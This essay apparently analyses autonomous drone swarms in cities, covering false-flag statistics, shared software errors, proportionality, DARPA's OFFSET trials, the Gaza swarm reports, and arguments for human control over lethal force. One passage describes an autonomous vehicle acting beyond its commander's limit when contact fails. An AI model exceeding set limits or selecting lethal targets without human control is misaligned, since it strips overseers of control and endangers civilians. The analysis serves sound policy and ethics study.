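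Buildings also block the view. A drone may see a van for only a second as the van crosses a gap between buildings, and it can't see how many people are behind a wall. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that drones in American trials had to descend to about five metres above the ground to inspect the sides of buildings. Their satellite positioning was off by as much as five metres, which is enough to confuse two neighbouring front doors.

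Radio links break in cities even when nobody is jamming them. The robots in Brown and Adams's study communicated through a base station that had to be in their line of sight, so buildings and trees sometimes cut them off. Even two robots a few metres apart couldn't exchange messages unless both could reach the station. A rival team used a mesh network, in which robots pass on one another's messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes how a partner's software posted some robots as relays inside large buildings to keep the others in contact. A mesh is better suited to a city, but a robot serving as a relay isn't searching, and losing it may cut off all the robots beyond it.

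In open country, the rule a drone follows when it loses contact matters mostly when the enemy is jamming. In a city, that rule may apply whenever the drone flies behind a tower block, and an operator's order to stop the attack won't reach it until it comes out again.

A neural network learns to recognise objects from examples, and a city at war may look unlike any of them. A network trained on pictures of missile launchers in fields and on parade grounds may have had few examples of launchers under collapsed balconies, or of the cranes, water tanks and rubbish lorries that resemble launchers from above. Shelling also changes the streets from week to week, so even pictures of the same city go out of date.

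### Why most of the flags can be wrong

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a swarm scans 1,000 objects in a city, of which 10 are lawful targets. Its software detects 95 percent of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other objects as targets.

| | Lawful targets | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 10 | 990 |
| Flagged as targets | 9.5 | 19.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 970.2 |

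On average the software flags 29.3 objects, of which 19.8, about two thirds, are not lawful targets. Its maker could still truthfully advertise that it classified 98 percent of the objects correctly. That figure is a poor guide to safety, because software that never flagged anything would be right 99 percent of the time.

Most of the flags are wrong because lawful targets are rare. If the same software watched a column of vehicles leaving a military base, and 500 of 1,000 objects were lawful targets, it would flag 475 of those targets and 10 other objects, so about 2 percent of its flags would be wrong. An army could therefore test a drone thoroughly at the front, get excellent results, and still have little idea how it would perform over a market.

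Better detection of real targets hardly helps. Even if the software found all 10, about 66 percent of its flags would still be wrong. To reduce that share to one in ten, its makers would have to cut the rate at which it flags non-targets from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

A person may check a flagged object, or the drone may go closer and look again, before any strike. But on these numbers, an autonomous weapon that attacks whatever it flags would attack about two wrong objects for every right one.

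### Errors that identical drones share

A swarm could reduce false flags by having a second drone check every flag and attacking only if both agree. If the two drones' errors are independent, the second drone wrongly confirms 2 percent of the 19.8 false flags, or about 0.4, and correctly confirms about 9 of the real targets. Only about 4 percent of the remaining flags are then wrong.

But suppose the first drone flagged a water tank because it is shaped like a missile container. A second drone with the same software will probably make the same mistake. In the worst case, it confirms every false flag, and two thirds of the flags are still wrong after the check.

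Shared errors also come in clusters. Imagine a raid in which 100 drones each inspect one civilian lorry, and each drone has a 2 percent chance of mistaking it for a target. If the errors are independent, the drones make two mistakes per raid on average, and ten or more in fewer than one raid in 10,000. Suppose instead that the software fails only when low sun falls on wet canvas. This happens in 2 raids out of 100, and every drone then makes the mistake. The average is still two mistakes per raid, but 98 raids out of 100 have none and the other two have 100 each.

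Testers would find the first fault easily, since 20 trial raids would produce about 40 mistakes. The second fault has a 67 percent chance of producing no mistakes in 20 trial raids.

Real swarms fall between these extremes. Taranta and colleagues could send new software to 50 robots in 5 to 15 minutes, so any fault in it would have reached all 50. They also found that supposedly identical robots behaved inconsistently, which suggests that errors from a dirty lens or a badly calibrated sensor would be more independent from one robot to the next. Fast updates also help once somebody notices a shared fault, because one correction fixes every drone. Designers can make errors less alike by combining heat sensors with ordinary cameras, or by giving the second drone a separately trained network. This adds cost and weight, though, and armies want swarms partly because the drones are cheap and interchangeable.

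### Ten strikes that each seem acceptable

Whether a swarm's strikes are proportionate may depend on what counts as one attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which doesn't settle whether a swarm that strikes ten targets has made one attack or ten. When they ratified the protocol, Britain, Germany and several other states declared that they would assess the advantage from an attack as a whole and not only from its parts. A state that assesses a swarm's advantage this way would find it hard to justify assessing the harm to civilians separately for each drone.

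Suppose ten drones attack ten ammunition lorries, and each strike has a 10 percent chance of killing one bystander. The commander can truthfully say that each strike will probably kill no civilian. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one civilian dies in the ten strikes is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The expected number of deaths is one. The attack may still be proportionate, because it also destroys ten lorries instead of one. If the total harm and advantage are just the sums across the strikes, judging each strike separately gives the same answer as judging the whole attack.

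In a city, the civilian harm from a swarm attack is often greater than the sum of the harm expected from each strike alone. Suppose a swarm targets ten substations, each of which powers a radar and part of a residential district. If one is destroyed, the other nine carry its load and residents lose electricity for an hour. If all ten are destroyed, the hospital and the water pumps stop working. Assessing each strike on the assumption that the other nine substations will survive would show little civilian harm every time, even though the attack as a whole could be grossly disproportionate.

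The military advantage of a series of strikes may not equal the sum of their separate advantages either. If an artillery battery has to stop firing after losing six of its ten ammunition lorries, strikes on the last four endanger bystanders for very little gain. In other cases, most of the advantage comes from the last strike. Destroying nine of the ten bridges into a district may achieve almost nothing because the enemy can use the tenth, while destroying all ten would isolate the garrison. Assessing each strike separately could then forbid an attack that is lawful as a whole.

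Planners should therefore judge proportionality across the whole attack, while distinction still applies to each strike separately. Akerson's analysis of the proportionality rule in *Applying Jus In Bello Proportionality to Drone Warfare* has a separate heading for the word "anticipated". This requirement is demanding for a swarm, because the commander has to assess the combined effect of the strikes before launch. That is feasible if people have listed the ten targets. If the drones themselves choose ten out of 30 substations, there are about 30 million possible combinations, too many for anyone to examine individually. Planners would then have to set limits in advance, such as no more than two strikes in any district.

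Such a limit requires the drones to keep a shared count. If buildings block communication between them, two groups may each record only half of the allowance as used when together they have used all of it. Planners could instead give each drone a fixed share before launch, but the drones would then be less able to take over one another's work.

### DARPA's trials in mock towns

The best-documented urban trials of large swarms are American. From 2017 to 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, which aimed to give small infantry units swarms of 250 or more air and ground robots. DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019) describes an early trial at Fort Benning in Georgia, in which the robots located points of interest and formed a perimeter around a building.

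The final trial took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border, in a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. Two teams took part, led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports more than 300 robots in their combined operations. Northrop Grumman's team, which included Taranta, brought 274 robots and had 174 in use at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Raytheon's team had hoped for a fleet of at least 250 but had 183.

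*Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021) reports that on 16 November the teams deployed over 100 robots to map the town and find a high-value target. However, the Raytheon team's records for that day show 74 real robots in the first 35 minutes, when most of the visitors were watching. The team's total reached 103 after it added 30 simulated robots, which appeared alongside the real ones in the commander's display.

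The phrase "one operator" also leaves out about a dozen people who kept the robots working. In Northrop Grumman's team, one person did control 174 robots by entering the orders, but a commander decided what the swarm should do. A third person monitored the robots' condition, and a fourth ran operations in the field, with the help of eight or nine support staff and a network engineer. Small drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes before somebody had to change their batteries.

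#### How hard the commanders worked

Raytheon's team measured the strain on its commanders, who directed the swarm in virtual reality. The commanders usually gave orders such as "survey this building" and let software pick the robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They estimated workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, speech and background noise. Of 12,181 estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) were above the overload threshold, equivalent to about half an hour in 17 hours.

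Overload was more frequent than average during busy periods. In the first 35 minutes on 16 November, 16.2 percent of the estimates were above the threshold, as the commander tried to free robots that were blocking one another and work out which ones the simulated enemy had disabled. The longest unbroken overload that day came a little later and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. In a real attack, such a period could easily include several decisions about whether to strike, made when the commander was least sure what the swarm was doing.

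The estimates are rough because the team had trained its algorithm on a different task and stress seems to have inflated the figures for physical effort. The commander may therefore have been less overloaded than the estimates suggest. But there were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. A tired lieutenant with two weeks' training would probably find the work harder. The organisers planned to have a soldier command the swarm at a later event.

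In a more recent experiment, reported in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 ordinary volunteers seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, though people tended to find the task more tiring after a small reduction than after no change. Accuracy fell when the number of drones jumped by eight. A commander whose drones disappear behind buildings and come back in groups would face similar jumps. However, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge, software could do most of this monitoring, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people would judge targets.

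#### What the trials left out

OFFSET used printed tags, similar to the square codes on parcels, to represent enemies, civilians, bombs and sources of intelligence, so it was not a trial of lethal targeting. The organisers put up 1,901 tags at Fort Campbell. When a robot's camera read a tag, the software looked up its number to find what it represented. From a distance, a robot could read only an outer tag, which showed "person" or "object". It had to go closer to read the inner tag, which showed whether the person was hostile, friendly or harmless.

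Using printed tags was a sensible way to test how well a swarm searches. In one run with 100 robots, Taranta and colleagues' swarm detected 600 tags in about 20 minutes. But the tags removed almost all the difficulty of recognition, because people can change their minds, hide weapons or resemble someone else, and printed tags can't. The trials therefore didn't produce a false-flag rate that could replace the invented 2 percent above. The robots' weapons were Bluetooth signals, so there was also no blast or damage to assess.

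Some of the abilities that would matter most in a city, such as sensing through walls, existed only in simulation. Others didn't work well enough. Errors in positioning and sensing kept Northrop Grumman's ground robots from entering buildings reliably, so its team was mostly limited to the opening surveillance phase. Raytheon's team lost much of a two-hour session on 17 November to radio network failures. Taranta and colleagues acknowledge that if their command software failed, nobody could command the swarm.

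These results are from 2021 and used cheap robots, and the drones in Ukraine have since become much better at navigation and recognition. The trials remain good evidence that one trained person can direct more than 100 robots in a search, but not that the same person could supervise 100 decisions to use force.

### The 2021 reports from Gaza

In May 2021, Israel and Hamas fought for 11 days in Gaza. Reports that summer said Israel had become the first country to use a drone swarm in combat, which would have been the first real test of one in a city. TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat* traces the claim to the Israeli outlet Walla News, which quoted the commander of a secretive paratroop company, identified only as "Major M."

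The more detailed accounts describe a search system with people in charge. According to StrategyPage (2021), one operator sent dozens of quadcopters to an area, where they used night-vision cameras to look for certain kinds of activity. Hamas launched rockets from back yards and alleys, so searching a wide area from above was an obvious use for the drones. Defense Update says the unit's drones had different jobs, including surveillance and strikes, and shared a network. Daily Alert, in what appears to be a summary of the same article, reports more than 30 missions against dozens of hidden targets in rural and urban areas. It adds that the system let ground troops direct airstrikes at targets they could see.

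As other outlets repeated the story, they made stronger claims. Fox News, relaying *New Scientist*, reported that the Israeli army had used AI "to identify and strike targets". Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021) called it a "true drone swarm". OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), an AI-written summary in an incident database, went further, describing the drones as "fully autonomous" and saying that they had attacked targets without human intervention after launch. None of the more detailed accounts supports that description.

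Many of the articles depend on one another, so their number is misleading. The Jerusalem Post's *Drone swarms are coming to the Middle East*, for example, quotes a science blog and mentions the *New Scientist* report. A RealClearDefense article reposted by NAE says that "not much is known about the event", yet two sentences later it says that the drones made collective decisions. The date is also doubtful, because Defense Update has the unit going into action on 6 May as the fighting erupted, but the war began on 10 May. UAS Vision quotes the Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar as saying it wasn't clear that these were the first swarm attacks, though he considered the event a milestone in the use of the technology.

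It is fairly likely that an Israeli unit used networked drones to find targets, and that one person could direct many of them. Nobody has described how the drones divided their work, so they may have been a swarm or only a group controlled by one operator. There is no good evidence that the drones chose whom to attack, and other weapons carried out at least some of the strikes. (Israel's later use of AI to generate target lists in Gaza is a separate matter.) The reports also give no figures for civilians harmed or wrong targets, so we can't tell from them whether swarms make urban fighting more or less dangerous for residents.

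### Small drones compared with artillery

A swarm that makes mistakes could still harm fewer civilians than the weapons armies already use in cities. An artillery shell can land well away from its target and can't turn back if a child runs into the street. A small drone carries much less explosive, can approach from a chosen side, and can break off at the last moment if its software or operator detects a reason to.

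*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful, because the principle of distinction regulates how people use weapons rather than the weapons themselves. That seems right, but a commander still has to judge whether they know enough about a particular district to use one there lawfully.

The argument from precision conflates hitting the chosen object with choosing the right one. In a hypothetical case, artillery with observers who identify targets correctly harms three civilians for each target it destroys. A drone harms an average of 0.3 civilians when it attacks a real target and two when it attacks a wrong object. If the drones strike everything that the software in the earlier example flags, they destroy 9.5 targets and harm about 42 civilians. That is 4.5 per target, more than artillery, even though each drone hits exactly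 what it aims at. If the software wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of other objects, the figure falls to about 0.5. On these assumptions, drones and artillery harm the same number of civilians per target when the rate of false flags is about 1.3 percent.

If a person reviewed each flag and rejected all the wrong ones, the drones would harm 0.3 civilians per target. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the small warhead and the camera, which a drone that needs human approval also has. The comparison between autonomous drones and artillery matters mainly when the link to the operator is broken and the strike is urgent. Even then, the army can also choose not to attack.

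Precise weapons also spare civilians only if the people using them try to. Swissinfo describes a report on Kherson in Ukraine, where Russian pilots used commercial quadcopters to drop explosives on cyclists, pedestrians and bus passengers. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was also small. Cheap, precise weapons may lead an army to attack more often. If each strike does a tenth of the harm but the army makes 20 times as many strikes, the total harm to civilians doubles.

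No army has published the records that researchers would need to test the case for small drones. The records would have to cover attacks on similar targets in similar districts, some by artillery, some by drones with human approval and some by autonomous drones. For each attack, they would have to show who or what selected the target, whether it was lawful, how many munitions the army used, and how many civilians were killed or injured. Simply comparing averages could make drones look worse than they are, because commanders may save them for the targets with the most civilians nearby. Researchers would also need the number of objects that the software examined and rejected, to calculate the rate of false flags and predict how the drones would do in a more crowded district.

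### The limits of simulation and mock towns

Simulation works well when designers understand every part of a problem. Brown and Adams used it to study traffic jams among robots leaving a crowded launch area, then compared the results with what happened in the field. They could do this because they knew how fast the robots flew, roughly how long the batteries lasted and how large the positioning errors were.

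Much less is known about a city's residents. In a simulated city, the designers decide how many civilians there are, what they carry and how closely their vans resemble military ones. Whether a 2 percent error rate is tolerable depends largely on what proportion of the objects detected are lawful targets, and in a simulation that proportion is an assumption. A mock town has real walls that block radio signals, but no residents. Actors can play them, though they know they are in an exercise and have no reason to flee, loot a shop or carry a wounded relative in a military blanket.

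Rare errors are another obstacle. To be 95 percent confident that software wrongly flags no more than 0.1 percent of civilian objects, testers would have to show it about 3,000 such objects without a single false flag. This calculation assumes that the 3,000 examples are independent. If testers filmed 30 vehicles 100 times each on one dry afternoon, they could easily miss a fault that appears only in low sun on wet canvas. An enemy would also have months to search for such faults, for instance by disguising a launcher as a water tank.

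Tests also cannot establish how much civilian harm is excessive. A trial could show that attacking the ten substations would cut power to the hospital for six hours, but people would still have to decide whether disabling the radars justified that harm.

Armies could learn more by running the recognition software on unarmed drones over real cities, or on existing footage, while analysts check every flag. This would measure how often the software wrongly flags real people and vehicles, without endangering anyone. A city at peace has less smoke and rubble and more traffic than one at war, so footage from a city under attack would be a more realistic test. But analysts often couldn't tell from the air, even afterwards, whether a person at an upstairs window had been holding a rifle, so they couldn't judge whether the flag was correct.

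## The case for human judgement over lethal force

No trial can establish how much civilian harm is excessive, so somebody has to judge that. Most governments agree that weapons should stay under human control. But the case for having a person judge each attack rests on five separate arguments, which don't all apply to the same weapons.

### From human control to human command

In 2011 British military doctrine described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The doctrine stated that letting such a drone fire by itself would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if its software assessed distinction and proportionality properly. Ministers meanwhile told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control.

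The British campaign group Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this promise meant little, because people always set some limits on a weapon's mission. It asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Operators and planners would need to know about the area, why a particular object had been suggested as a target, and the likely effects of hitting it. A person would have to act deliberately to start the attack, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome. One attack could cover several objects, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed fresh thought.

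That year Christof Heyns, the UN's rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. As the phrase spread, people often dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* pointed out that it could then mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over each attack. A general who can ground a fleet of drones controls the weapons but may have no say over which lorry one of them hits.

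Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre concluded that informed action was central to meaningful human control, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. Article 36 (2015) likewise insisted that control must be more than "pressing a button when instructed by a computer", though neither description specifies how much a person has to know.

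#### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a fuller theory, based on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of free will. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may see the reason to go outside and help an injured stranger, but his phobia keeps him from acting on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to processes that run partly through software and weapons, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

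*Tracking* requires that the whole system, people and machines together, respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts. Such a system would detect children at the target and hold back, and its behaviour would change if the facts changed. A system can be right every time so far and still fail this requirement. The paper describes a classifier that correctly distinguished wolves from huskies in every new picture, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

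*Tracing* requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who helped design or use the system, understands it, and accepts that others may blame them for its effects. That person needn't be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

These conditions do not match the usual division into systems with a human in, on or out of the loop. An operator who approves every shape on a screen fails the tracking condition if he would have approved a school bus just as readily. A ship's missile defence could meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot, provided it does not fire at airliners and the ship's officers know its faults.

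The theory leaves open whose reasons count. If the Russians who sent drones to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia didn't care about bystanders, a drone that ignored bystanders was responding to the senders' reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, but they accept that people will disagree about which those are, and that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends.

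#### Command instead of control

Some researchers who work on military robots think control is the wrong aim. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, find it paradoxical to build autonomous machines and then restrict them until a person can supervise every action, especially over radio links that an enemy will attack. They would rather extend to machines the practice of mission command, in which an officer sets a task's purpose and limits and leaves the method to subordinates. A machine would act within the commander's intent, and the unit as a whole would answer for the result.

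In their example, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to check with him if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves the detour.

Giving an ambulance more authority when it loses contact is sensible, since waiting might kill the patient. In an armed drone, the same rule would widen the machine's authority to kill. Mission command also works among soldiers partly because a subordinate knows the law and can be ashamed of breaking it. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, doesn't apply to machines in the same way. An earlier version of the idea, which they credit to a 2023 paper by Devitt, seems safer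 for weapons. It uses "advanced control directives", modelled on the instructions patients leave about their care, to limit a machine to well-bounded actions that people have considered beforehand.

A monograph with a similar emphasis from the US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement and to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. This approach suits attacks on warships in an empty sea much better than attacks in a city, where the relevant facts may appear a minute before the strike.

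### Legal judgement needs context

The most familiar argument for human judgement is legal. The law of war requires decisions that depend on context, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Software that matches objects to a target profile can't make those decisions, so a person must make them, close enough to the strike to know the facts.

Article 36 adds that no formula determines when harm becomes excessive. Lawyers disagree about what to count and how to treat uncertainty, and the law develops as people act, criticise one another and respond. The group argues that if machines made these judgements, the law would no longer consist of individual people's moral decisions, even if the results were acceptable.

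A story told by Paul Scharre illustrates the role of context. According to Freethink's *Should war robots have “license to kill?”*, his Ranger sniper team was watching a route on the Afghan border when a farmer spotted them. Scharre says they expected fighters to come, but a small girl with goats came towards them from the village, apparently reporting their position by radio. A scout can be a lawful target at any age, but nobody in the team suggested shooting her.

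Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that designers could write such judgements into the software, for example by forbidding attacks on anyone the size of a child. But a list of exceptions covers only the cases somebody has thought of, and a weapon that called off its attack in every other hard case would hardly ever fire in a town. The argument for human judgement is therefore much stronger against autonomous weapons used in crowded places than against those used in empty ones. It also assumes that the people who replace the software will judge well.

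### Ramos's mistake in Afghanistan

Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, bases his case for human judgement on a decision he got wrong. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, and the three platoons on the ridge had already taken several casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

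Human judgement achieved little before the shooting, even though Ramos had air support, working radios, well-trained men and three sources that agreed. He acted well afterwards, immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. His story is a good example of why someone should answer for an attack, but it does not show that people identify targets better than machines do.

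Given only the same three reports, software would probably have reached the same conclusion. It might even have assigned that conclusion a higher probability if it had treated the reports as independent. They may not have been, because men who have heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to assume that anything moving is the enemy. The Rangers on that ridge were armed, so an autonomous weapon searching for armed men there could also have attacked them.

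Software that tracked every Ranger's position could have warned Ramos. He concedes that AI which combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The most helpful system for him would have been one that checked his decision, and it would not have needed the power to choose targets or fire.

Ramos rejects going further because he thinks that software only computes probabilities and that more data will never turn this into judgement. His own case can't support so strong a claim. A machine doesn't need to understand what a rifle is to tell one from a broom more reliably than a man who has been fighting for twenty hours.

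### Arkin's case for machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, challenges the argument for human judgement in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, writing that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". Soldiers often break the law of war, and fear, anger, revenge and exhaustion are among the main reasons. Robots need not have any of these, so they might one day obey the law better than soldiers do. If that would save civilians, there may be a duty to use them.

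The fullest evidence is in Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, which draws on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10 percent of them admitted mistreating civilians, by needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect, and 17 percent thought troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

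Arkin's best point is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait to be sure and take on the risk that would otherwise fall on the civilian. A soldier who waits may die, which gives him a reason to shoot first. Arkin also thinks robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. He mentions it as a possible factor in the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Scenario fulfilment might also explain what Ramos's men saw.

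Arkin's claims for the technology are modest, and citing him in favour of today's autonomous drones overstates them. He expected robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, "not soon and not easily", and his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. He listed telling fighters from civilians among the unsolved problems. He also supported Heyns's call for a moratorium until such weapons met international standards.

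#### What people get wrong

Later evidence supports his low opinion of human accuracy. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

In 2026 an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Early suspicion fell on AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said that human analysts had missed the school or failed to enter it in the targeting database, although it appeared in public business listings. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

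These cases show that people make terrible mistakes, but not that an autonomous weapon would make fewer. CNA's figure is a share of casualties, but researchers would need the number of errors per decision to compare people with machines. Software trained to find men with rifles might also mistake a sickle for a rifle. The school was a fixed target that people had chosen in advance, so that strike is an argument for better checking before launch.

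Evidence from Somalia, also indirect, suggests the opposite. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American strikes there that used Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for AI in targeting. It found that civilian harm increased, and it found no sign that the software had reduced it. The Intercept published the work as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Harm can rise because an army strikes more often or in different places, so the increase doesn't prove that the software was at fault. But it weakens the claim that AI has already made targeting more humane.

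#### The right comparison

Arkin compares robots with soldiers on the ground, but the realistic alternative to an autonomous drone is usually a remotely piloted one. Its pilot is also out of danger and can wait before firing, which removes much of the advantage of a robot that doesn't need to protect itself. Part of Arkin's case still holds. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) notes that drone pilots still suffer fatigue, distress and mental overload, which lead to errors.

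He also proposes that robots working alongside soldiers report crimes. The survey suggests this is badly needed, since 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had killed or injured an innocent civilian. But an unarmed camera could do this, so the proposal doesn't require autonomous weapons.

Emotion also restrains people. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which only 15 percent of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions, and treats it as evidence that armies struggle to make men fight. Historians have since questioned those figures. But if the figures are even partly right, reluctance to kill has spared many lives, and a robot would have no such reluctance.

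Arkin is probably right that a machine could in principle follow the law better than a frightened soldier, but nobody has shown that one does so in combat. If someone did, the legal argument for human judgement would be much weaker, but several other arguments don't depend on machines making more mistakes than people.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

The responsibility argument for human judgement is that someone must answer for a wrongful death, and a machine can't. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* quotes a warning from a 1979 IBM training manual in its account of the Zaporizhzhia strike: "A computer can never be held accountable." If the machine chose the target, perhaps no person knew or intended enough to be held accountable either, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

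Hepworth and colleagues deny that such a gap exists, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to the launch. Arkin agrees that a human must always bear the responsibility, as with any other weapon. The Zaporizhzhia attack seems to support them, because people sent explosive drones to a petrol station in a city and can clearly be blamed for that, whatever the software selected.

But the person named as responsible may not be the right person to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Convicting an officer who had none of these would be unfair, and a court might refuse. A person who approves a strike with no means of checking it can be blamed for a decision that was hardly theirs. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on soldiers who fight alongside machines, examines how such partnerships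 could also contribute to moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes was wrong.

The tracing condition closes much of the gap. Like the drunk driver, a commander who launches a weapon without finding out how it behaves is responsible for the earlier choice. If the makers hid a fault from him, they are responsible instead. This requires somebody to understand the weapon well, which is harder for a swarm whose behaviour emerges from many interactions.

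Even when the designers, testers and commander all take proper care, an unforeseeable fault will sometimes kill a civilian. That can happen with an ordinary missile too, and most people would call it an accident. The responsibility argument therefore applies only to autonomous weapons that the people who build and launch them don't understand well enough to deserve blame.

Zampaglione and colleagues raise a related worry about a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they cause. Even if someone can be held legally accountable, operators may feel less responsible and take less care. This psychological claim could also be true of remotely piloted drones.

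### Killing by target profile

Many people would object to letting an autonomous weapon kill anyone, even if it made fewer mistakes than any soldier. On their view, killing a person can be justified only if someone has considered that person and found a reason to do it. They argue that when a weapon attacks because sensor readings match a target profile, nobody has considered the victim, and so the killing denies the victim's dignity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute a version of this objection to the Holy See.

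*Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on the ethics of these weapons, argues that killing without anger is not necessarily more humane, because systematic violence was a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. This is a good answer to Arkin's confidence in unemotional machines, though it applies just as well to an efficient human bureaucracy.

But soldiers have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't think about each man in it. Horowitz says in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. He adds that a radar-homing missile will hit a radar even if it is on top of a hospital. He thinks weapons like these are far better than the area bombing of the Second World War.

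Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the gunner has a reason to fire on those particular men, because they are enemy soldiers holding that trench. If a drone searches a whole district for people who match a profile, nobody has a reason to attack the particular people it finds. This difference is real, but it shrinks as the search area does, and very little of it remains if the drone searches only the trench.

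The argument is also hard to apply to machines with people inside. An autonomous attack on a warship might kill two hundred sailors, and the Red Cross would permit such attacks within limits. Defenders of the argument could reply that the ship is a lawful target whoever is aboard, whereas a soldier on foot is himself the target and may be trying to surrender. But surrender matters here because it affects whether the attack is lawful, and a weapon that recognised surrender perfectly would remove that part of the distinction.

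Finally, requiring human approval could lead to more deaths. If attacks that people approved would kill ten villagers and autonomous ones would kill five, a strict defender of dignity must accept the five additional deaths, a choice most of the villagers would presumably oppose. Dignity seems a good reason to avoid autonomous attacks on people when the expected harm is similar either way, but it is hard to defend as an absolute rule.

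### Orders that people can refuse

A government that wants to massacre civilians or shoot protesters normally needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. Replacing those people with autonomous weapons would make such crimes easier because the weapons don't refuse orders. The danger would grow as the weapons became more accurate and followed orders more reliably.

Soldiers rarely refuse orders, and a government may replace those who do, as China's did after General Xu's refusal in 1989. The survey of troops in Iraq is not encouraging either. Arkin mentions the possibility of robots that refuse orders, and lists the military's likely reluctance to allow this among the objections to his programme. A government that planned a massacre could in any case remove the robots' ability to refuse from their software. Article 36 argues that a decision to obey the law has moral value only if the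 person could have decided otherwise. Hardly anyone would want to field a weapon that was free to choose to commit crimes.

Even rare refusals can offset the benefits Arkin hopes for. Suppose a war causes 100 unlawful civilian deaths, 60 from orders and 40 from soldiers' fear and anger. Robots that halved the 40 would save 20 people. But if soldiers had been refusing a quarter of the unlawful orders, full obedience would have caused 80 deaths instead of 60. Robots that carried out every order would therefore kill 20 more people, cancelling the gain. In an army whose leaders never give such orders, there would be no extra deaths to offset the lives saved.

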